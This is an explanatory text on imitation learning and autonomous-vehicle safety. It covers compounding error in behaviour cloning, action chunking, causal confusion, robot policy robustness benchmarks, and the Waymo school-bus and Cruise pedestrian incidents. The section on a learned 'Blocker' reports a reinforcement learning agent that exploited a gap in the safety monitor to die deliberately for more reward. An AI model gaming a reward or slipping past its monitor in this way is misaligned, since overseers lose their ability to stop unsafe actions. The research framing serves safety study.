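Some systems, such as an inverted pendulum, are unstable, meaning they don't settle by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for certain unstable systems with enough state variables, a copying policy's error can double at every step until it reaches a fixed limit. No choice of policy or algorithm prevents this if the expert's recordings are the only data.

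More varied recordings can prevent exponential growth in the error. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region and the expert reliably brings the system back, the bound on ordinary behaviour cloning's error in use grows only in proportion to $T$ once its copying error is small enough. In the lane example, recordings that start a few centimetres to either side of the centre would show the driver steering back, so a policy that steers outwards would no longer fit the recordings.

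### Choosing from a list

Policies that choose from a list of actions can do much better than the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied policies trained with log loss, the negative-logarithm loss usually used for such choices. The policy that minimises the total log loss over the recordings is the one that makes the recorded runs, as a whole, most likely.

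Let $p$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, $p$ is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. This removes the usual problem of moving from the expert's states to the policy's. If a whole run can cost at most $R$, the extra cost is at most $pR$. With $n$ recorded runs and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

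$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. This is consistent with $T^2\varepsilon$, which describes the effect of increasing $T$ while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recorded runs, and a longer task provides more steps per run to learn from. In the 100-step example, $p$ is at most 0.1. If the task doubles in length and $p$ stays at 0.1, the limit on costly steps rises from 10 to 20, whereas $T^2\varepsilon$ would rise to 40. If the only cost is a single crash, the limit on the added crash risk stays at 10%.

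The result requires the set of candidate policies to include the expert. For the result not to depend on the length of the task at all, the policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural-network policies do. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, using a learner whose network had the same design as the expert's. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task. The gap did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. The walking figure has continuous actions, so the gap does not always grow exponentially in continuous control.

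When the policy can't represent what the expert does, task length can matter again. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined policies that copy an expert but see only part of what it sees. Behaviour cloning's performance depended strongly on task length, although Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks. This suggests that the mismatch between policy and expert is a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of data. Such mismatches are also common on real roads, where a driver can feel ice that a camera doesn't show.

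The guarantee is also of little use when actions are continuous, because any difference from the expert's action counts as a disagreement. If the policy almost always differs slightly from the expert, for example by braking at 3.001 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², then $p$ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't rule out the worst possible performance. Extra data doesn't solve this. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a simple class of smooth functions for which $n$ examples reduce the average error to about $1/n$, but the chance of matching the function exactly stays at zero.

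Many robot models round their actions to a fixed set of levels, which makes exact matches possible again but adds a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) showed that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with $T$ if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

### Acting without looking

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before the next observation. A chunked policy can avoid the exponential lower bound because it doesn't base every action on the current state, so it isn't "simple".

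Suppose an offset shrinks by 10% per step if left alone, but the policy was trained as if the offset also changed sign each time. The policy responds by adding 0.2 times the current offset at each step. This would turn an offset of 1 into −0.7 in the system it was trained for, but in the real system the offset grows to 1.1 after one step and 2.14 after eight.

Now suppose the policy plans eight actions from a single observation. It predicts that the offset will shrink, so its planned corrections also shrink, and the offset then depends mostly on the real system's own stability. After eight steps the offset is 0.48. The policy's prediction is still wrong, but the policy reacts to it only once every eight steps.

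Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version of this result. If the real system is stable when left alone, and the policy would stabilise the system it implicitly expects, then long enough chunks keep the policy's error in use within a constant multiple of its copying error, however long the task is. The policy must carry out the chunks, not just predict them. On a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while training the policy to predict further ahead had a limited effect. On a simulated running robot, which is unstable when left alone, chunking made performance much worse.

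Chunking has other benefits, so its success in robotics isn't good evidence that compounding error was the main problem. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, these delayed policies did at least as well as chunking. One reason is that people react late, so the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error but found that delay alone often reduces it as much. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error was a major factor only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. The best number of actions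 to execute depended more on whether the past influenced the expert's actions.

Chunking also delays the response to anything new. A car that travels at 15 m/s and carries out actions in chunks of eight, at ten actions per second, covers 12 m before it can react to a pedestrian.

Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through repeated refinement, can escape the bound in a different way because their randomness can depend on the state. Suppose a system multiplies an offset by the same factor at every step, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the policy can't observe which. The policy can choose at random, with equal probability, to add or subtract 1.1 times the offset. Half the time this cancels the offset exactly, and otherwise the offset grows by a factor of 2.2. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has an offset, but in that run it is about 2,700 times its original size.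 This policy looks good on average under a cost function with an upper limit, but a rare enormous error may be worse for safety than a frequent small one. A policy with memory can do better by inferring the sign from the first step and cancelling the offset from then on.

In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies strayed less than policies trained by ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunking improved them further. This result doesn't show that the diffusion policies learned anything like the coin toss. Lazzati and colleagues point out that diffusion policies in practice rarely split their actions between clearly different options, and found no significant splitting in their own policies.

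### Which result applies to which policy

The growth rates in this table describe how errors or their bounds change with the length of the task.

| Policy and system | Growth with task length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses from a list, with a fixed error rate on the expert's states | At most quadratic | Ross and Bagnell |
| Chooses from a list, trained with log loss, same parameters at every step, can represent a deterministic expert | None if the total cost is capped, linear if every step can cost 1 | Foster and colleagues |
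| Continuous and "simple", stable system, narrow expert data | Exponential in some systems | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous and smooth, well-spread data from an expert who corrects errors | At most linear | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous with long enough executed chunks, stable system | None | Zhang and colleagues |
| Any continuous policy, unstable system, expert data only | Exponential in some systems | Simchowitz and colleagues |

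A developer often can't tell which row applies. A robot arm may be stable with a low-level controller that tracks a target position, but unstable without it. It's also hard to check whether a network can represent the expert's policy, particularly when the expert is a person.

### What held-out recordings miss

A score on held-out recordings doesn't show how a policy responds to its own errors. If the expert in the lane example always drives exactly in the centre, the policies with $a = 0.9$ and $a = 1.1$ get the same score, although the second leaves the road.

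A policy can even score well because it relies on an input that will mislead it in use. Spencer and colleagues describe a driving policy that receives the previous action as an input. Suppose the recordings contain ten decisions per second and the expert driver switches between accelerator and brake once every ten seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action will match the expert 99% of the time on held-out recordings, where the previous action is the expert's. On the road, it would keep repeating its own previous action and never switch pedals.

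When a policy chooses its actions from a list, a developer can learn more from the same recordings by scoring whole runs instead of single steps. If the policy disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in 1% of all possible expert runs, it will also depart from the expert in 1% of its own runs. The developer can estimate that percentage from held-out expert runs. An accuracy of 99.9% per step is less reassuring, because up to one in ten 100-step runs could contain a disagreement. Scoring whole runs doesn't work when continuous actions have to match exactly, because nearly every run contains some small disagreement.

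Running the policy gives more direct evidence, but only if the test is hard enough. Spencer and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning did very well on popular simulated benchmarks, because the policy could represent the expert's behaviour and the tasks were simple. They concluded that these benchmarks don't reproduce the compounding errors that developers see in self-driving cars.

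## Why do learned actions become unsafe in unfamiliar states?

Training data constrain a policy's actions only in states similar to those in the data. In other states, its actions depend on the network's design and the details of its training, neither of which necessarily favours safe actions. A policy can reach these unfamiliar states through compounding errors, or it can start in one, for example because someone has moved the camera or the car is going faster than the expert ever drove.

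### Two rules that fit every label

In the earlier example, the expert approaches a wall at 15 m/s, starts braking 40 m away and brakes at 3 m/s² until the car stops 2.5 m short. Two quite different rules reproduce this exactly:

- Rule A brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the wall is 40 m away or less.
- Rule B works out the braking needed to stop 2.5 m from the wall, $v^2/2(d-2.5)$, and starts braking at that rate once it reaches 3 m/s².

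More recordings of this expert can't distinguish the two rules, because Rule B's formula gives 3 m/s² at every point of the expert's stop. But if the car arrives at 20 m/s, Rule B starts braking about 69 m from the wall and stops in time, while Rule A starts braking only at 40 m and hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). Rule A made no copying errors, and it is the simpler rule because it ignores speed.

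### The brake light

A policy can also learn to rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two policies trained on the same driving recordings. The first policy's images show only the road, while the second's also show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both reach a low training error, but the second learns to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

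Like the earlier policy that repeats its previous action, this one gets almost every recorded frame right. It fails in the frame where the car has to start braking, before the light comes on.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake-light illustration on five simulated tasks. They showed some policies their previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings, but those that saw their previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the policies that saw their previous action had lower held-out error than the others but scored worse when they played.

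The paper also cites driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a policy the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out recordings, but the distance it drove fell by almost half. Its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although the counts varied widely.

To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could switch each input on or off, then ran different combinations and kept those that earned the most reward. On the two simplest tasks, this took only tens of runs. With a real car, though, each run would mean driving with a policy that might rely on the wrong inputs. They also tried asking the expert what to do in selected states, which needs no rewards but worked less well.

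Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the policy in these tests can observe everything relevant, so behaviour cloning would learn the right rule with enough varied data and a suitable network. They repeated experiments in which others had found behaviour cloning weak, this time with stronger optimisation and different networks, and report reasonable results. If they are right, more recordings of the moment when braking starts could fix the brake-light policy. But they agree that even unlimited data would not be enough if the real cause of the braking were missing from the input.

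The problem still occurs in current robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trained a small network to correct a large robot policy. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, and the network learns the difference between the person's action $a_h$ and the action the robot intended, $a_b$. If the network's correction is $\Delta$, its error is

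$$\Delta-(a_h-a_b)=(a_b+\Delta)-a_h.$$

The right side is the error of a policy that copies the person's whole action. If the network receives $a_b$ as an input, it can cancel $a_b$. It then has to learn the entire action from a few corrections and loses the large policy's skill.

In a simulated test of placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. The success rate fell to 40% with a correction network that received the intended action, but rose to 95% with one that received only the size of the intended movement.

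### What the expert could see

A driver who leans forward may see a child whom a parked van hides from the car's fixed camera. Suppose this happens in one approach out of twenty, and the camera images look the same in all of them. The driver brakes at 5 m/s² in that one and coasts in the other nineteen. A policy that minimises squared error will brake at the average rate, 0.25 m/s², in all twenty. That is far too gentle to protect the child, and more recordings of the same kind only make the estimate of the average more precise.

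If the images also show the brake light, the light is the best available clue that the driver has seen a hazard. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes such a hazard as a hidden confounder, an unseen cause of both the braking and the light.

A policy may be unable to reproduce its expert because, for example, some information is hidden from it or its network is too small. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the recordings cover the states the policy reaches.

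| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Do the recordings cover the policy's states? | What happens with unlimited recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Follows from exact copying | Behaviour cloning recovers the expert |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though some states may be rare | Errors can compound, but a simulator can help to correct this |
| Hard | No | No | Avoiding compounding errors requires asking the expert about new states |

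In the Goldilocks regime, a developer can run the policy in a simulator to see which states it visits, then give more weight in training to recorded states that it visits more often than the expert did. If the policy reaches a state five times as often as the expert, errors there count five times as much. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong to this regime, but they don't demonstrate it. Reweighting can stop errors from compounding, but it can't give the policy information it has no way to observe, such as the presence of a child hidden behind a van.

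Even in the easy regime, a policy is safe only if it starts from the same kinds of situations as the expert. For example, Rule A copies the expert perfectly at 15 m/s but crashes at 20 m/s.

### The average of left and right

Sometimes the expert has two safe options, and a policy trained on both learns an unsafe one in between. Suppose an object lies in the middle of the road, and half the drivers pass 2 m to its left while the other half pass 2 m to its right. A policy that always passes on the left matches half the drivers and is 4 m away from the others, so its average squared error is $(0+16)/2=8$. A policy that drives straight at the object is 2 m away from every driver, so its average squared error is only 4. Training with squared error therefore favors the policy that hits the object.

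The same thing can happen between states, even if the drivers are consistent. Suppose they all swerve left when the object is slightly to the right of centre, and right when it is slightly to the left. A policy whose steering changes smoothly with the object's position must steer straight ahead, toward the object, for some position in between. If the recordings contain no object in that position, the training data has no label there to correct the policy.

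A learned safety monitor can make a similar mistake. *TAIL-Safe* relies on the assumption that an action between two safe ones, in a state between theirs, is probably safe too. This is reasonable when a robot picks up an object, because moving the gripper slightly usually changes little. *TAIL-Safe* also limits its assurance to objects within about 5 cm and 30° of their expected position and orientation. The assumption is wrong for a car that has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other, because steering between the two safe paths would hit the obstacle.

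A policy that chooses from a list of actions can pick left or right without averaging them. A diffusion policy can too, although Lazzati and colleagues rarely saw diffusion policies split their actions this way.

### A judge trained on an earlier policy

Some developers train a second model to block a policy's unsafe actions. The second model learns from states that the policy visited during human labelling. If the policy later learns to behave differently, it can reach states that are absent from the second model's training data.

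*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied this in three Atari video games. Two of the researchers supervised new reinforcement learning agents, watching every frame for about four and a half hours and blocking any action that would cause a "catastrophe". The computer stored each state and proposed action with a label showing whether the person had blocked the action. An image classifier called the Blocker then learned to predict these labels and took over supervision for 12 to 24 hours. The researchers chose its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some safe actions.

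A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. In Pong it worked even on an agent that had previously learned to seek out the forbidden area, so a judge can still work on an unfamiliar policy.

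Road Runner was harder because a catastrophe, defined as losing a life on the first level, can happen in more varied ways. The Blocker reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still left one death in every 10,000 frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed much worse. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The agent therefore gained from any way of dying that the Blocker missed. Deaths were mostly rare for 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looked different from the others.

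Wrong labels also contributed. The researchers looked through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure came from bad labels and how much from unfamiliar states. But the original Blocker had stopped most deaths until the agent changed its behaviour, so unfamiliar states probably contributed too.

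Labelling new states takes longer as the policy improves, because it attempts fewer catastrophes. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one catastrophe in every 166 observations. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

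*UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to keep the judge up to date by training it alongside the policy. It still relies on a person who can take over.

### Robots after someone moves the camera

Tests of robot policies show how much unfamiliar conditions matter. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. Several of these models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of these tasks, with changes to the camera, the lighting, the objects' positions and other conditions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on the same variants. These included "world-action" models such as FastWAM, which also learn from video how scenes change.

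The table gives success rates in percent. The first two rows come from Fei and colleagues and the other three from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Robot starts in a different pose | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 86.5 |
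| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 79.5 |

Changing the lighting did little harm in these simulations. Moving the camera or the robot's arm did much more harm, probably because moving either one changes which movement is correct for a given image.

Wang and colleagues tested six models, whose average success rates on the original tasks differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. When conditions other than the instruction were altered, the rates differed by up to 14.6 points. π0.5 had the lowest score on the original tasks and the highest under altered conditions. Three of the six results are provisional, but the gap was just as large among the other three models. The models also differ in size and training data, so this isn't a clean test of underdetermination, but it does show that nearly perfect scores on familiar tasks are not enough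 to identify the policy that copes best with unfamiliar ones.

Some of these models also rely on the wrong cue. When Fei and colleagues removed the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on one group of tasks. When they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If someone tells such a robot to pick up a plastic cup instead of a glass, it may still reach for the glass.

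These figures measure success rather than harm, so a robot that hesitates until time runs out and one that knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove both count as failures. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores leave out the severity of collisions and how close people are, and shouldn't be used to certify safety.

### Does more varied pretraining solve the problem?

The evidence largely supports the view that these failures reflect narrow training, and that models trained first on much larger and more varied data will have fewer of them. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared policies trained on a single task with policies first trained on many tasks and then specialised. In simulation, the pretrained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions.

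Changing the pretraining data has produced similar gains on real robots. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested π0.5 and a policy pretrained on videos of people. Both succeeded in 85% of attempts under familiar conditions, but when the lighting changed, π0.5 fell to 45% and the other policy to 70%. In *RoboGene* (2026), a policy pretrained on a more diverse set of tasks had a 40.2% success rate across five kinds of change, compared with 19.0% for one pretrained on tasks designed by people.

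The amount of data matters too. In the hard real-world tests in *SWAM* (2026), a policy with no additional video pretraining never succeeded. With 22,500 hours of video it succeeded 33% of the time, and with 90,000 hours 49%. The increase from 33% to 49% is about 8 percentage points for each doubling of the video. At that rate, reaching 99% would take more than six further doublings, or over 5.7 million hours in total. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but they suggest that adding more video alone may be an inefficient way to make a policy reliable.

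Recent models do much better on some of the changes that made earlier ones fail. A model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) succeeded in 94.5% of LIBERO-Plus tests with a moved camera, though its gains were smaller when the robot's starting pose or the layout changed. By contrast, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success from new starting poses but only 60.9% with a moved camera. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on putting a mug in a microwave, which they chose because π0.5 did badly at it. It succeeded 94.8% of the time, and 99.6% after they added an operator's corrections to its prompt. However, it sets occasional target positions for the robot and is too slow for continuous fine control.

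Variety in training helps most with the kinds of change it covers. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful trajectories from varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that practising with one object in more scenes raised success in new scenes by as much as 36.5 percentage points, but the improvement didn't transfer to new objects. Practising with eight objects did improve success with new objects, at least with the better of two training methods.

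*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) attributes its policy's tolerance of visual changes to pretraining, but reports worse performance when objects differ greatly in position or shape. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds no dependable link yet between training loss and success when a robot acts on its own, so a developer can't assume that a lower loss means a safer robot.

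More data can correct a policy only if the data contain evidence against the unsafe behaviour. Recordings of cars approaching at different speeds would rule out Rule A, and enough recordings of the moment when braking starts would show that the brake light isn't the cause. But more hours from the same camera won't reveal the child behind the van, so the developer has to add a sensor. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a squared-error policy will drive straight at it, however many recordings it is trained on. The developer then has to change how the policy represents its choices.

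## How large is the gap on public roads, and how can it be measured?

Researchers choose which conditions to change in a benchmark, but nobody chooses them on public roads, where the failures that matter may be too rare for any test to include. Official files on the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise describe cars that took actions their designers considered safe in situations where those actions were dangerous. These cases show how such failures happen, but measuring how often requires a different kind of evidence.

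### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm when children are getting on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

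Austin had more cases on record because its school buses carry cameras. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a 20 November letter to Waymo, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from delaying priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo, the feature caused no problems around school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off because their software determined that they were in its way.

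Getting out of a bus's way is sensible when the bus is trying to leave, but not when it is letting children off. The same feature was receiving different input, so a test of the feature alone could have missed the problem.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that moving out of a bus's way no longer took priority over waiting for it. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked by email whether Waymo would suspend service during school hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

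### More violations after the update

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix didn't work, because the update didn't reach every car until 17 November. Violations after that date are harder to explain by the incomplete rollout.

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo collected data with two cars for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that "another two or three violations" followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January 2026. By early March, the district had issued 25 tickets since August, according to The Texas Tribune.

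Waymo told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that the session covered "various light patterns and conditions", so its engineers may have suspected that the cars had trouble recognising the bus's signals, as well as the fault described in the recall. Waymo was still reviewing the data in January, so the violations soon after the session may have happened before any of the data were used to update the cars. They therefore don't show that the data were useless.

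At least one later violation involved human error. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus on the opposite side of an Austin street and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

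The agent's answer was in effect a wrong safety label, given while the car was driving. The car had taken the safe action by itself, then abandoned it because of the label. A better driving policy might have checked the answer, but retraining the car to stop for buses would not have prevented this violation.

### A majority of an unknown number

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

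The update may still have had an effect. Cars ran the faulty release widely for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 50 weeks. Most incidents would have happened after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. The real numbers are unavailable because NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

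The local counts don't supply the missing information. Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and had issued only 25 tickets by March 2026, so NHTSA's majority probably includes incidents from elsewhere. Reuters reported six violations in Atlanta, while a school spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that there had been nine since May 2025.

In reply to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March (also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre, 2026). This statement is encouraging if it is complete, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it, and most schools close for the summer. On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls, each covering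 all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault resembles the school-bus problem because in both cases a stopped car moved off too soon.

The public record does not show how Waymo trained the system, so nobody outside the company can attribute the faulty predictions to labels alone. Wrong or missing labels could have contributed, but so could a change in the network, a hand-written priority between two rules, or the way the network and the rules worked together. The case does show that cars can repeatedly take an unsafe action even when their developer knows the correct one and the law states it clearly.

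Labels based only on collisions would mark all these violations "safe", because nobody was hit.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, then set off again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned.

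Cruise had designed the car to pull over after certain collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection program determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case, the program misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic.

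Let $s$ be the true state, with a person under the car, and $\hat s$ the state the program inferred, with damage to the side. If $a$ is pulling over, the recovery values from earlier may be

$$Q(\hat s, a) \ge 0 \quad\text{but}\quad Q(s,a) < 0.$$

A label that marks pulling over as safe after a minor side impact could be correct, but it would not have protected the pedestrian, because the car mistook a different situation for a minor side impact and pulled over.

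The car had some of the information it needed to avoid the mistake. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. In Austin, a Waymo car did wait for remote help but got the wrong answer, so this safeguard depends on the helper's judgement, and choosing a safe fallback action is a separate problem.

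Cruise engineers designed the pull-over response, so the case does not show a policy copying a demonstration. The company did not disclose whether the collision classifier was learned. Earlier in the sequence, when the pedestrian first walked across the Cruise car's lane, a learned model predicted that she would be clear before the car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the next lane, where the other driver hit her. The higher speed left the Cruise car less time to react when she ended up back in its lane.

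Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the updated car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports show the company in the best possible light, and one crash can't establish a rate. But even at one collision every 10 million miles, a fleet would have a 61% chance of driving five million miles without one.

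### Replaying a drive or driving it

Developers look for such failures with two kinds of test. In an *open-loop test*, the policy receives recorded observations and proposes an action for each one, but the recording continues unchanged. The score is usually how closely the proposed actions match the recorded ones. In a *closed-loop test*, run in a simulator, on a test track or on a road, the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

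Suppose a recorded driver waits 20 seconds behind a school bus, and a policy makes ten decisions per second, or 200 in total. At each decision, it has an independent 1% chance of choosing to drive on. In an open-loop test, a wrong choice has no effect, since the next frame still shows a stationary car behind the bus. The policy agrees with the driver 99% of the time. In a closed-loop test, the first wrong choice takes it past the stop arm. The chance that it waits for the full 20 seconds is

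$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%,$$

so it illegally passes the bus in 87% of stops.

NAVSIM's four-second replay falls between the two kinds of test because the planner chooses only once. If the replay began as a car approached a school bus, a planner that stopped would receive the full score for avoiding a collision, and the test would end before the planner could make a different choice.

Open-loop tests are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, use real camera images, and can quickly rule out a policy that doesn't brake when the recorded driver did. But developers would need a recording from a car that had just run over a person to test Cruise's post-collision response this way.

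A simulator can create that situation safely, but only if somebody thinks to include it. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations of comparable circumstances. To simulate this before the crash, the team would have had to imagine another car throwing a pedestrian into its car's path. Koopman notes that staff later used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her. A simulator may also get the physics, the camera images or other people's reactions wrong. Road tests avoid those errors, but a failure can injure someone.

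### How much zero failures prove

A closed-loop test without failures puts a limit on the failure rate. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials has the same probability $p$ of failure. The probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

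$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3% (more precisely, 2.95%). If the true rate were higher than this, 100 successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance. The true rate could also be lower, even zero.

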